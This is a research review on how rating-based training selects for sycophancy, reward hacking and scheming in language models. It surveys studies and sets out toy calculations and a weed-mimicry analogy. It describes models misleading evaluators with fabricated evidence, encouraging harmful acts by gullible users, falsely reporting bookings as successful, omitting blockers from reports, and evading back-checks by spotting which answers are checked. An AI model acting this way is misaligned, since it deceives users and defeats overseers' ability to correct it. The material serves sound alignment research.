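AI safety researchers use the behavioral selection model, from December 2025, to predict which motivations training will favour. It treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the AI does, often only in particular contexts. As in Turner's account, a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns a reward, somewhat as an auditor in a competitive market gains clients through its opinions.

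To use the model, a researcher draws a diagram of causes and effects. For instance, a coding model might get one reward for the tests its program passes and another from a reward model. The pattern affects the program, the program affects both rewards, and the rewards affect how much influence the pattern has after training. That influence has further consequences, such as greater power to achieve a long-term aim. The researcher then asks, for each possible motivation, whether a pattern with that motivation would act in ways that increased its own influence.

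Three kinds of motivation can do this about equally well. Fitness-seekers aim at influence itself or at something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Schemers seek reward as a step towards something that influence would let them achieve later. The third is a mixture of narrower drives, such as one to pass tests and another to satisfy the reward model, which together produce high-scoring behaviour.

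In a model trained on ratings, the mixture can include both fixed habits and habits triggered by particular cues. A model that seeks approval is a fitness-seeker if approval determines its reward, while a model that uses approval as a means to another goal is a schemer. A model that tries to be accurate is at a disadvantage wherever raters prefer convincing errors to correct answers, as in the earlier example.

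If this is right, selection and intent are compatible explanations, because selection explains how a pattern gained its influence and intent describes how it works. Natural selection has no aims, but it produced animals that hunt on purpose. Similarly, a market could favour companies that deliberately look for lenient auditors, if those companies survived longer, even though nobody designed it to.

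Evidence that the ratings selected for flattering answers is therefore not evidence against intent. The selection-only account may be right that capture can begin without anyone intending it. But if selection produces a model that works out how to mislead its raters, the capture that follows depends partly on the model's intent.

How likely training is to produce approval-seeking depends on where it starts and how varied it is. Suppose a model at first answers from habit 99 per cent of the time and seeks approval 1 per cent of the time. The two score equally well with familiar raters, but approval-seeking scores 0.3 higher with unfamiliar ones because it involves working out what they like. If 5 per cent of training involves unfamiliar raters, its average lead is 0.015. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting point (*b* = 0.05 in the reweighting formula), approval-seeking ends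 up producing about 1.3 per cent of the answers. If every rater is unfamiliar, it ends up producing about 80 per cent. A real network does not divide neatly into these two patterns, but varied training should generally favour an aim over a long list of habits.

The model's proponents do not expect training always to find the highest-scoring motivation. A language model starts with habits from the text it learned from, and it may never try some behaviours that would earn more reward. They also mention several other factors that could matter as much as reward. A single aim that works everywhere may be simpler to encode than many separate drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits may need less computation than pursuing such an aim. A model that seeks reward only as a means may eventually lose its original aim, because training never exercises it.

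Another argument for expecting schemers is that there are far more possible long-term aims than ways of aiming at reward. Critics reply that counting possible aims proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. They also point out that developers now train models on written descriptions of how they should behave, and it is not clear how the behavioral selection model accounts for this.

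The order of events may matter too. If early training punishes a model for a crude trick, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned a high score. A single diagram of rewards leaves out this path dependence. It also leaves out reflection, since a capable AI might think about its own aims and revise them, or pick up ideas from other AIs. The proponents have since said that reflection and deliberation might be the main source of AI motivations. The behavioral selection model is probably most useful for systems that do little of either.

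It also risks circular reasoning. Its definition of a motivation is broad enough to fit any behaviour, because we can always credit an AI with a drive to do whatever it did. Stigler's inference from effects to purposes had the same weakness. To learn anything about a model's aims, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the supposed motivation predicts what the model does next.

### Errors that human evaluators missed

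Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on approval can make errors harder for people to detect. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

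For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too little data on people's judgements of programs, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. They based this on a pilot study in which people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

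They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after its training on rewards.

| | Questions, rewards from similar judgements | Questions, rewards from Arena votes | Programming |
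|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In one version of the question task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on them after the models were trained and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless.

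The trained models fabricated evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program from the earlier model passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

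The researchers also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, these models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. On the question task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", because this training had rewarded the answers and not the arguments. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right. The comparison is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

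Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended" sophistry, meaning that the developers did not intend it. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to mislead people. A model could mislead people on purpose even if its developers never wanted it to, so the term does not settle whether the model intends to mislead anyone.

A fixed habit is enough to explain the programming result. Programs that handled easy cases earned the reward even if they failed on hard ones, so training made such programs more common. The evaluators also tended to test easy cases, so they missed the failures on hard ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests, but it could have passed them without predicting anything.

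Training with the accurate reward does not settle this either, because it produced a different model. A test of intent would change what a single model expected of its evaluator. For example, the researchers could have told the trained programming model that an expert would run all the tests and checked whether it wrote better programs, or at least more readable ones.

Researchers tried to detect the misleading behaviour inside the model. An earlier detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A modified version did little better than chance on this model's programs. This would make sense if the model was not trying to deceive anyone, but the detector could also have been looking for the wrong signal.

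### Users who could be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on the reactions of users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

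In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers divided the users into two groups. Users in the first group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them, while the others gave good ratings to sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could give opposite answers to two prompts that differed only in how they described the user's character.

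A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 0.6 with users who can be swayed and lowers it by 0.6 with everyone else. If the model encouraged everyone, its average rating would change by:

0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.6 = −0.576

If the model encouraged only the 2 per cent of users who can be swayed, its average rating would rise by 0.012. Training on ratings therefore discourages the model from encouraging everyone, but rewards it for encouraging the users who can be swayed, however few they are, as long as it can recognise them from cues.

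A cue-dependent habit best explains the results. The model could have learned to respond to certain user descriptions with encouragement, without representing the users' ratings at all. The results also held when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible, so the model could evidently learn to use other signs.

Williams and colleagues looked for intent in the written reasoning of a model trained with users of whom 10 per cent could be swayed. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often seemed willing to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. The training had not included any written reasoning, so the ratings had changed the model's justifications without rewarding them directly. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but they draw no firm conclusion about intent because a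 model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The three changes in the table would provide better evidence. For example, the researchers could have kept the description of a gullible user but told the model that this user could not rate the conversation. If the encouragement had continued, that would have been evidence of a habit, whereas if it had stopped, approval-seeking would have become more plausible.

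Another result was probably less deliberate than it looks. In a different set of conversations, a booking tool failed in a way users could not see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The booking model stopped learning to lie about success, but it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Selection alone could have produced this change, because the filter had removed the obvious lies from the rewarded examples and left many of the subtler answers. A person who made the same change, however, would seem to have switched tactics to avoid being caught.

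The simulated users are a serious limitation, although the researchers argue that a small minority of real people may well rate answers this way. The results also apply less directly to paid raters. A model usually has no information about the paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Fixed habits are therefore more likely when developers train on paid ratings, and habits that target particular people are a greater risk when they train on feedback from users.

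### Evidence from newer models

Habit alone can explain much of the recent evidence on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues, for example, made a model's output more sycophantic by sorting its answers, without changing the model itself. The GPT-4o update flattered users generally, as we would expect from a fixed habit, but users could give a thumbs-up at any time, so the model could also have been seeking approval.

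Experiments on persuasion also provide little evidence about intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. This shows that an AI with such an incentive can change beliefs, but not that training on ratings would give it one. Belief change also measures an answer's effect, which could be the same whether or not the AI intended it.

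The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is more informative, because changing a model's beliefs about its grader is close to replacing the rater. A model with only fixed habits should not have responded to this change, yet even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did, so fixed habits cannot fully explain its behaviour.

Omissions from a model's reports on its own work are harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that holds up a software task, such as a missing file.

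Under the usual definition of deception, a model that leaves a problem, such as a missing file, out of its report deceives the user only if it intends the user to believe something false. The omission could also be a habit learned from graders who preferred reports that sounded complete. Telling the model to mention problems would not distinguish between these explanations, because the model might obey in either case. A better test would be to tell the model that the user already knows about the missing file. If it had left the file out to keep the user from finding out, it would no longer have that reason.

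Developers also look for models that reason about how they will be tested or scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. In ordinary games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to play it. A model that wrote "the grader will only check the summary" and then neglected the rest of its work would come close to the planning that Carroll and colleagues describe, if the written reasoning had guided its behaviour. Mentioning a grader alone would be much weaker evidence, since a careful student also thinks about what an examiner is asking for.

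A model may also detect that it is being evaluated. This makes intent harder to test, though detecting an evaluation is not itself an intention to mislead. A model that recognises an experiment may discount a researcher's statement that nobody will rate its answer, and keep pleasing the rater as a model with a fixed habit would.

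## Whether capture without intent is easier to correct

Developers often can't tell whether a model flatters its raters out of habit or on purpose, but the difference could affect how hard the flattery is to remove. A habit doesn't react to attempts to remove it. Optimists can build a general argument on this:

1. Training pushes a model towards pleasing its raters through selection, without anyone intending it.
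2. Selection of this kind does not anticipate the next correction.
3. People can therefore close the gaps in their measure faster than training finds new ones.
4. So continual correction keeps the measure close to what people want.

Shapira and colleagues' explanation of sycophancy through selection fits the opening claim, as does Turner's account of reward. The idea of closing gaps comes from common practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write that developers who repeatedly collect ratings and retrain the reward model aim to "iteratively close the gap between proxy and true reward". *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise argues that the reward must change as the policy does.

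Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are optimistic partly for a related reason. They argue that developers can alter a neural network directly and run many controlled experiments on it, which nobody can do with a person. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent in their essay, which Steven Byrnes disputes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

None of these writers states the whole argument. Two of its claims are reconstructions of what the optimistic view seems to need: that selection does not anticipate correction, and that people can therefore work faster than training does.

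### Weeds that came to look like rice

Weeds are a good test of whether selection without foresight can defeat a corrector, because plants have no intent. In Vavilovian mimicry, named after the Russian plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, a weed comes to resemble a crop because people keep removing the weeds that look different from it.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* (2019) describes a genetic study of barnyard grass, a common weed in rice fields. The ordinary form sprawls and has red stems, while the form that mimics rice grows upright and has green stems. For hundreds of generations, farmers in Asia weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. The researchers estimate that the mimic arose in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago, when the population was growing quickly and a new rice variety allowed two harvests a year. They found signs of selection in parts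 of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including one that controls shoot angle.

Hand weeding is a convincing explanation for the genetic changes in the weed, although the genomes don't show what caused the selection. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light among crowded rice plants, but that would not easily explain the green stems. The date of the changes also fits the historical record of more intensive farming.

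The farmers wanted fewer weeds but ended up with weeds they could not tell from the crop. Selection produced this result without foresight because the farmers kept applying the same test. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives another example, false flax, which looks like cultivated flax, ripens at a similar time and has seeds of similar size.

Changing the test removes the mimic's advantage. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the form that mimics rice never became widespread in the country's main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines, which do not pick out plants by eye. Longjiang Fan, who led the study, asks in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* whether the weeds are now losing their resemblance to rice, and what part herbicides play.

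Barnyard grass has since adapted to herbicides too, through selection. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which examined 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries, found multiple mutations that make barnyard grass resistant to herbicides. This adaptation required no foresight, because farmers kept using herbicides long enough for resistance to spread.

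How long this takes depends on how much the weeds vary and how well the farmers can tell them apart from rice. Suppose 60 per cent of rice-like weeds survive each year's weeding, compared with 50 per cent of the others, and all survivors leave the same number of seeds. The ratio of rice-like weeds to others grows by a factor of 1.2 a year. If one weed in a million looks like rice at the start, half will look like rice after about 76 years. If the survival rates are 51 and 50 per cent, it takes about 700 years. If no weed looks like rice at the start, rice-like weeds can't spread until a mutation produces one.

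A farmer who changed methods every decade would stay well ahead of such a weed. AI developers have less time, because a training run can contain hundreds of rounds of selection.

### Retraining the reward model

Wolf and colleagues tested how far repeated correction helps. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between answers from the latest policy, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters. Over the rounds, the gap between the retrained model's scores and the simulated raters' scores shrank. Keeping all the earlier ratings and restarting the policy from its original state each time helped most. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

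These results support the hopeful argument, but only for the gap between the reward model and the raters. The experiment used the simulated raters' verdicts as its measure of quality, so it could not show what happens when the raters themselves are wrong.

Developers can also collect ratings much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the training program updates the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, again with simulated raters. Frequent ratings alone were evidently not enough, since earlier methods that used fresh ratings collapsed after some number of batches and the new one needed an extra adjustment to avoid this.

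Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to correct specific faults in a reward model. They used a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences to train a language model to reply to patients as a counsellor. The reward score rose over the 200 training steps, but the quality of the replies on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent.

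The researchers then made about 15,000 new pairs of replies. In each pair, the reply labelled as better was good and had none of the faults they had found, while the other had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. When they trained the policy against the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell, and the policy mostly exploited different weaknesses. The reward model's overall accuracy on test cases had hardly improved, rising from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent.

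Correcting the policy during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for any new one it found. With these penalties, quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. On a second task, writing short stories, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without them. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have exaggerated the benefit, but the gain was about as large when a different model judged it.

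Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also report success with correction during training. They had one model search for weaknesses in a reward model while another learned to detect the resulting answers. Reducing the reward for suspicious answers then made sycophancy and padding less common without making the trained model less useful.

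Other experiments show how often a new exploit can be found after a repair. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model attacked marking criteria that had already been repaired once. It found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent), and a second round then repaired these. The repairs cut the average lead of an exploit over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer came out ahead in only a third of the tasks.

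*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found something similar in benchmarks for AI agents. Patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but most left plenty of room for new ones. Repeated patching did steadily reduce cheating on four of the more carefully designed benchmarks.

Repairs can also make the remaining exploits harder to notice. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated societies that patch loopholes in their rules. New loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds. Later ones often reused an earlier mechanism more subtly, because many patches had addressed only its visible form. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares the general pattern to "whack-a-mole", since each fix tends to lead to gaming of something nobody was monitoring.

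Whether developers can keep up depends on how many exploits they can see. Suppose each round of training produces five new exploits, and developers close 80 per cent of the open ones they can see. If they can see all of them, the number open will settle at about six. If one in ten is hidden from them, the number of visible ones will still settle at about six, but one hidden exploit will accumulate every two rounds. After 100 rounds, about 50 exploits will be hidden, roughly nine-tenths of the total, yet the developers would seem from their records to have the problem under control.

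### Combining several judges

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, so that a bad answer scores well only if most of them overrate it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that this reduced exploitation, especially when the models had different initial training. Some exploitation remained because all the models shared some errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much shared errors matter. If each of *J* judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

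variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five judges cuts the variance to 20 per cent of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 60 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even 100 judges cut it only to about 50 per cent, which is slightly less of a reduction than two independent judges would give.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates flattery by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if flattery deserved the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can tell the two cases apart from the scores alone without further assumptions. Developers need some outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answers.

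### Giving raters better information

No program can check most of the qualities that developers use ratings for, so researchers have tried to make the raters more accurate. An early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), found that people wrote much more complete critiques with help from an AI critic. People and AI together also invented fewer faults than the AI did alone.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help with raters who checked 1,918 sentences from AI answers for factual accuracy. The table shows how often each method was right.

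| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

When the AI showed raters its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice, and by then the fullest form of help made them less accurate than they were without it.

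In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this on little-known developments in science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to only 57.6 per cent, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could have been chance.

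*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an AI critic helped weaker AI judges in three of five pairings, where the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked its criticisms.

None of these experiments trained a model against the assisted judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did, using mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the policy. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held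 up. Training with an exact check of the answers reached 77.3 per cent.

However, in early trials the critic, which was meant to protect the judge, learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques and won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They could measure the damage because they had the right answers, which a developer training a model to be tactful would not have.

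### Which remedies work against which mechanism

Developers can also borrow remedies from auditing. The table compares six remedies. The comparison rests mostly on reasoning about how each mechanism works, because few experiments test the remedies separately. In a back-check, a second evaluator repeats some of the judgements. A held-out test is one that developers do not use to train models or choose between them.

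| Remedy | Sorting | Influence | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of evaluators | Prevents evaluator shopping, but not the sorting of answers in training | Weakens the threat of dismissal | Does little, since a manipulator can mislead whichever evaluator it gets |
| Pay unlinked to verdicts | Helps strict evaluators stay in business | Removes a financial motive, though evaluators may still take sides | Does little, since a deceived evaluator needs no motive |
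| Rotation | Ends long matches with lenient evaluators, but may give a company more chances to choose | Limits favours that build up over years | Does little if the manipulator can learn about the new evaluator |
| Back-checks | Expose lenient evaluators and overrated answers | Make leniency riskier | Work only if the manipulator can't predict or fool them |
| Better-informed raters | Leave fewer blind spots where errors can collect | Reduce honest mistakes, but not willing leniency | Help unless the manipulator controls the information |
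| Held-out tests | Reveal drift in a model's answers | Provide a standard that the evaluator cannot bend | Fail if the model recognises the test |

In Gujarat, combining the first, second and fourth remedies made the same audit firms more honest, but the factories there mostly weren't deceiving their auditors. If they had secretly cleaned their chimneys before each visit, random assignment and fixed pay would not have helped.

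Back-checks are more useful against manipulation if they come as a surprise. Suppose a model gains 0.5 in approval by overstating how sure it is, and a developer checks 20 per cent of answers and deducts 4 points for each overstatement. If the model always overstates, its average gain is:

0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.3

Training will therefore remove the habit. But if the model can recognise which answers the developer will check, it can be honest in those and overstate in the rest, for an average gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same back-check then rewards the model for distinguishing the answers that will be checked from those that won't.

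Selection can produce this behaviour without intent, as when the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target the 2 per cent of users it could sway. But a habit learned this way depends on cues that occurred in training, so it doesn't protect the model against a different kind of check, just as a weed's resemblance to rice doesn't protect it against herbicides. A model that understands why developers check its answers could recognise a new kind of check the first time it encounters one.

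### How corrections can go wrong

Optimists can reply that uncoordinated errors are easier to find because nothing is trying to hide them. The habits that Baldo and colleagues found support this. By the end of training without penalties, more than 90 per cent of the counselling replies showed at least one habit on the researchers' list, and almost all the short stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Another model could spot many such habits from 32 samples. A model with a fixed habit also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so tests are a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

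This is an advantage, but it does not guarantee that errors will be visible. The barnyard grass that resembled rice was hard to spot even though it was not trying to hide. The absence of intent helps most when the corrector has another way to check, such as an exact test of some answers or an expert with more time.

Sceptics can also point out that a developer may try several fixes and keep the one that raters like best. If one fix removes convincing errors and another makes them harder to notice, the second may well get better ratings, and the developer can choose it without wanting a misleading model. Developers also choose among evaluators, so they may drop a strict check because it keeps giving unwelcome results. Reforms can lose their effect in other ways too, as when opinion shopping in the United States fell after 2004 and then returned.

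Baldo and colleagues' method drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies at a training step shows the penalised behaviour. This keeps the list of penalties short and is fairly safe when the behaviour is a habit, because the method can add a new penalty if the habit returns. However, a model that understood the rule could stop the behaviour until the penalty was dropped and then resume it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but a rule that is sensible for unintended errors could fail against a model that anticipates correction.

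Continual correction may even favour models that work out what an evaluator will approve of, because it varies the evaluator during training. Each time a developer closes a gap in the evaluator, these models can adapt, while a model with a fixed habit of exploiting that gap loses the reward for it.

How likely this is depends partly on how strongly training selects against such systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the selection could be strong. Even if possible models with hidden aims vastly outnumbered honest ones, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals would cut the number of goals by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. He also thinks scheming requires rather specific conditions, since the model would need an ambitious long-term goal and good reason to think that earning reward now would serve it.

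A training update can remove a goal only if the goal affects the model's score, and a model that behaves well to protect a hidden aim can score as well as an honest one. Training could still favour the honest model because scheming takes extra reasoning, a disadvantage that Carlsmith considers especially important. That disadvantage may be small for a model that already reasons at length about every task.
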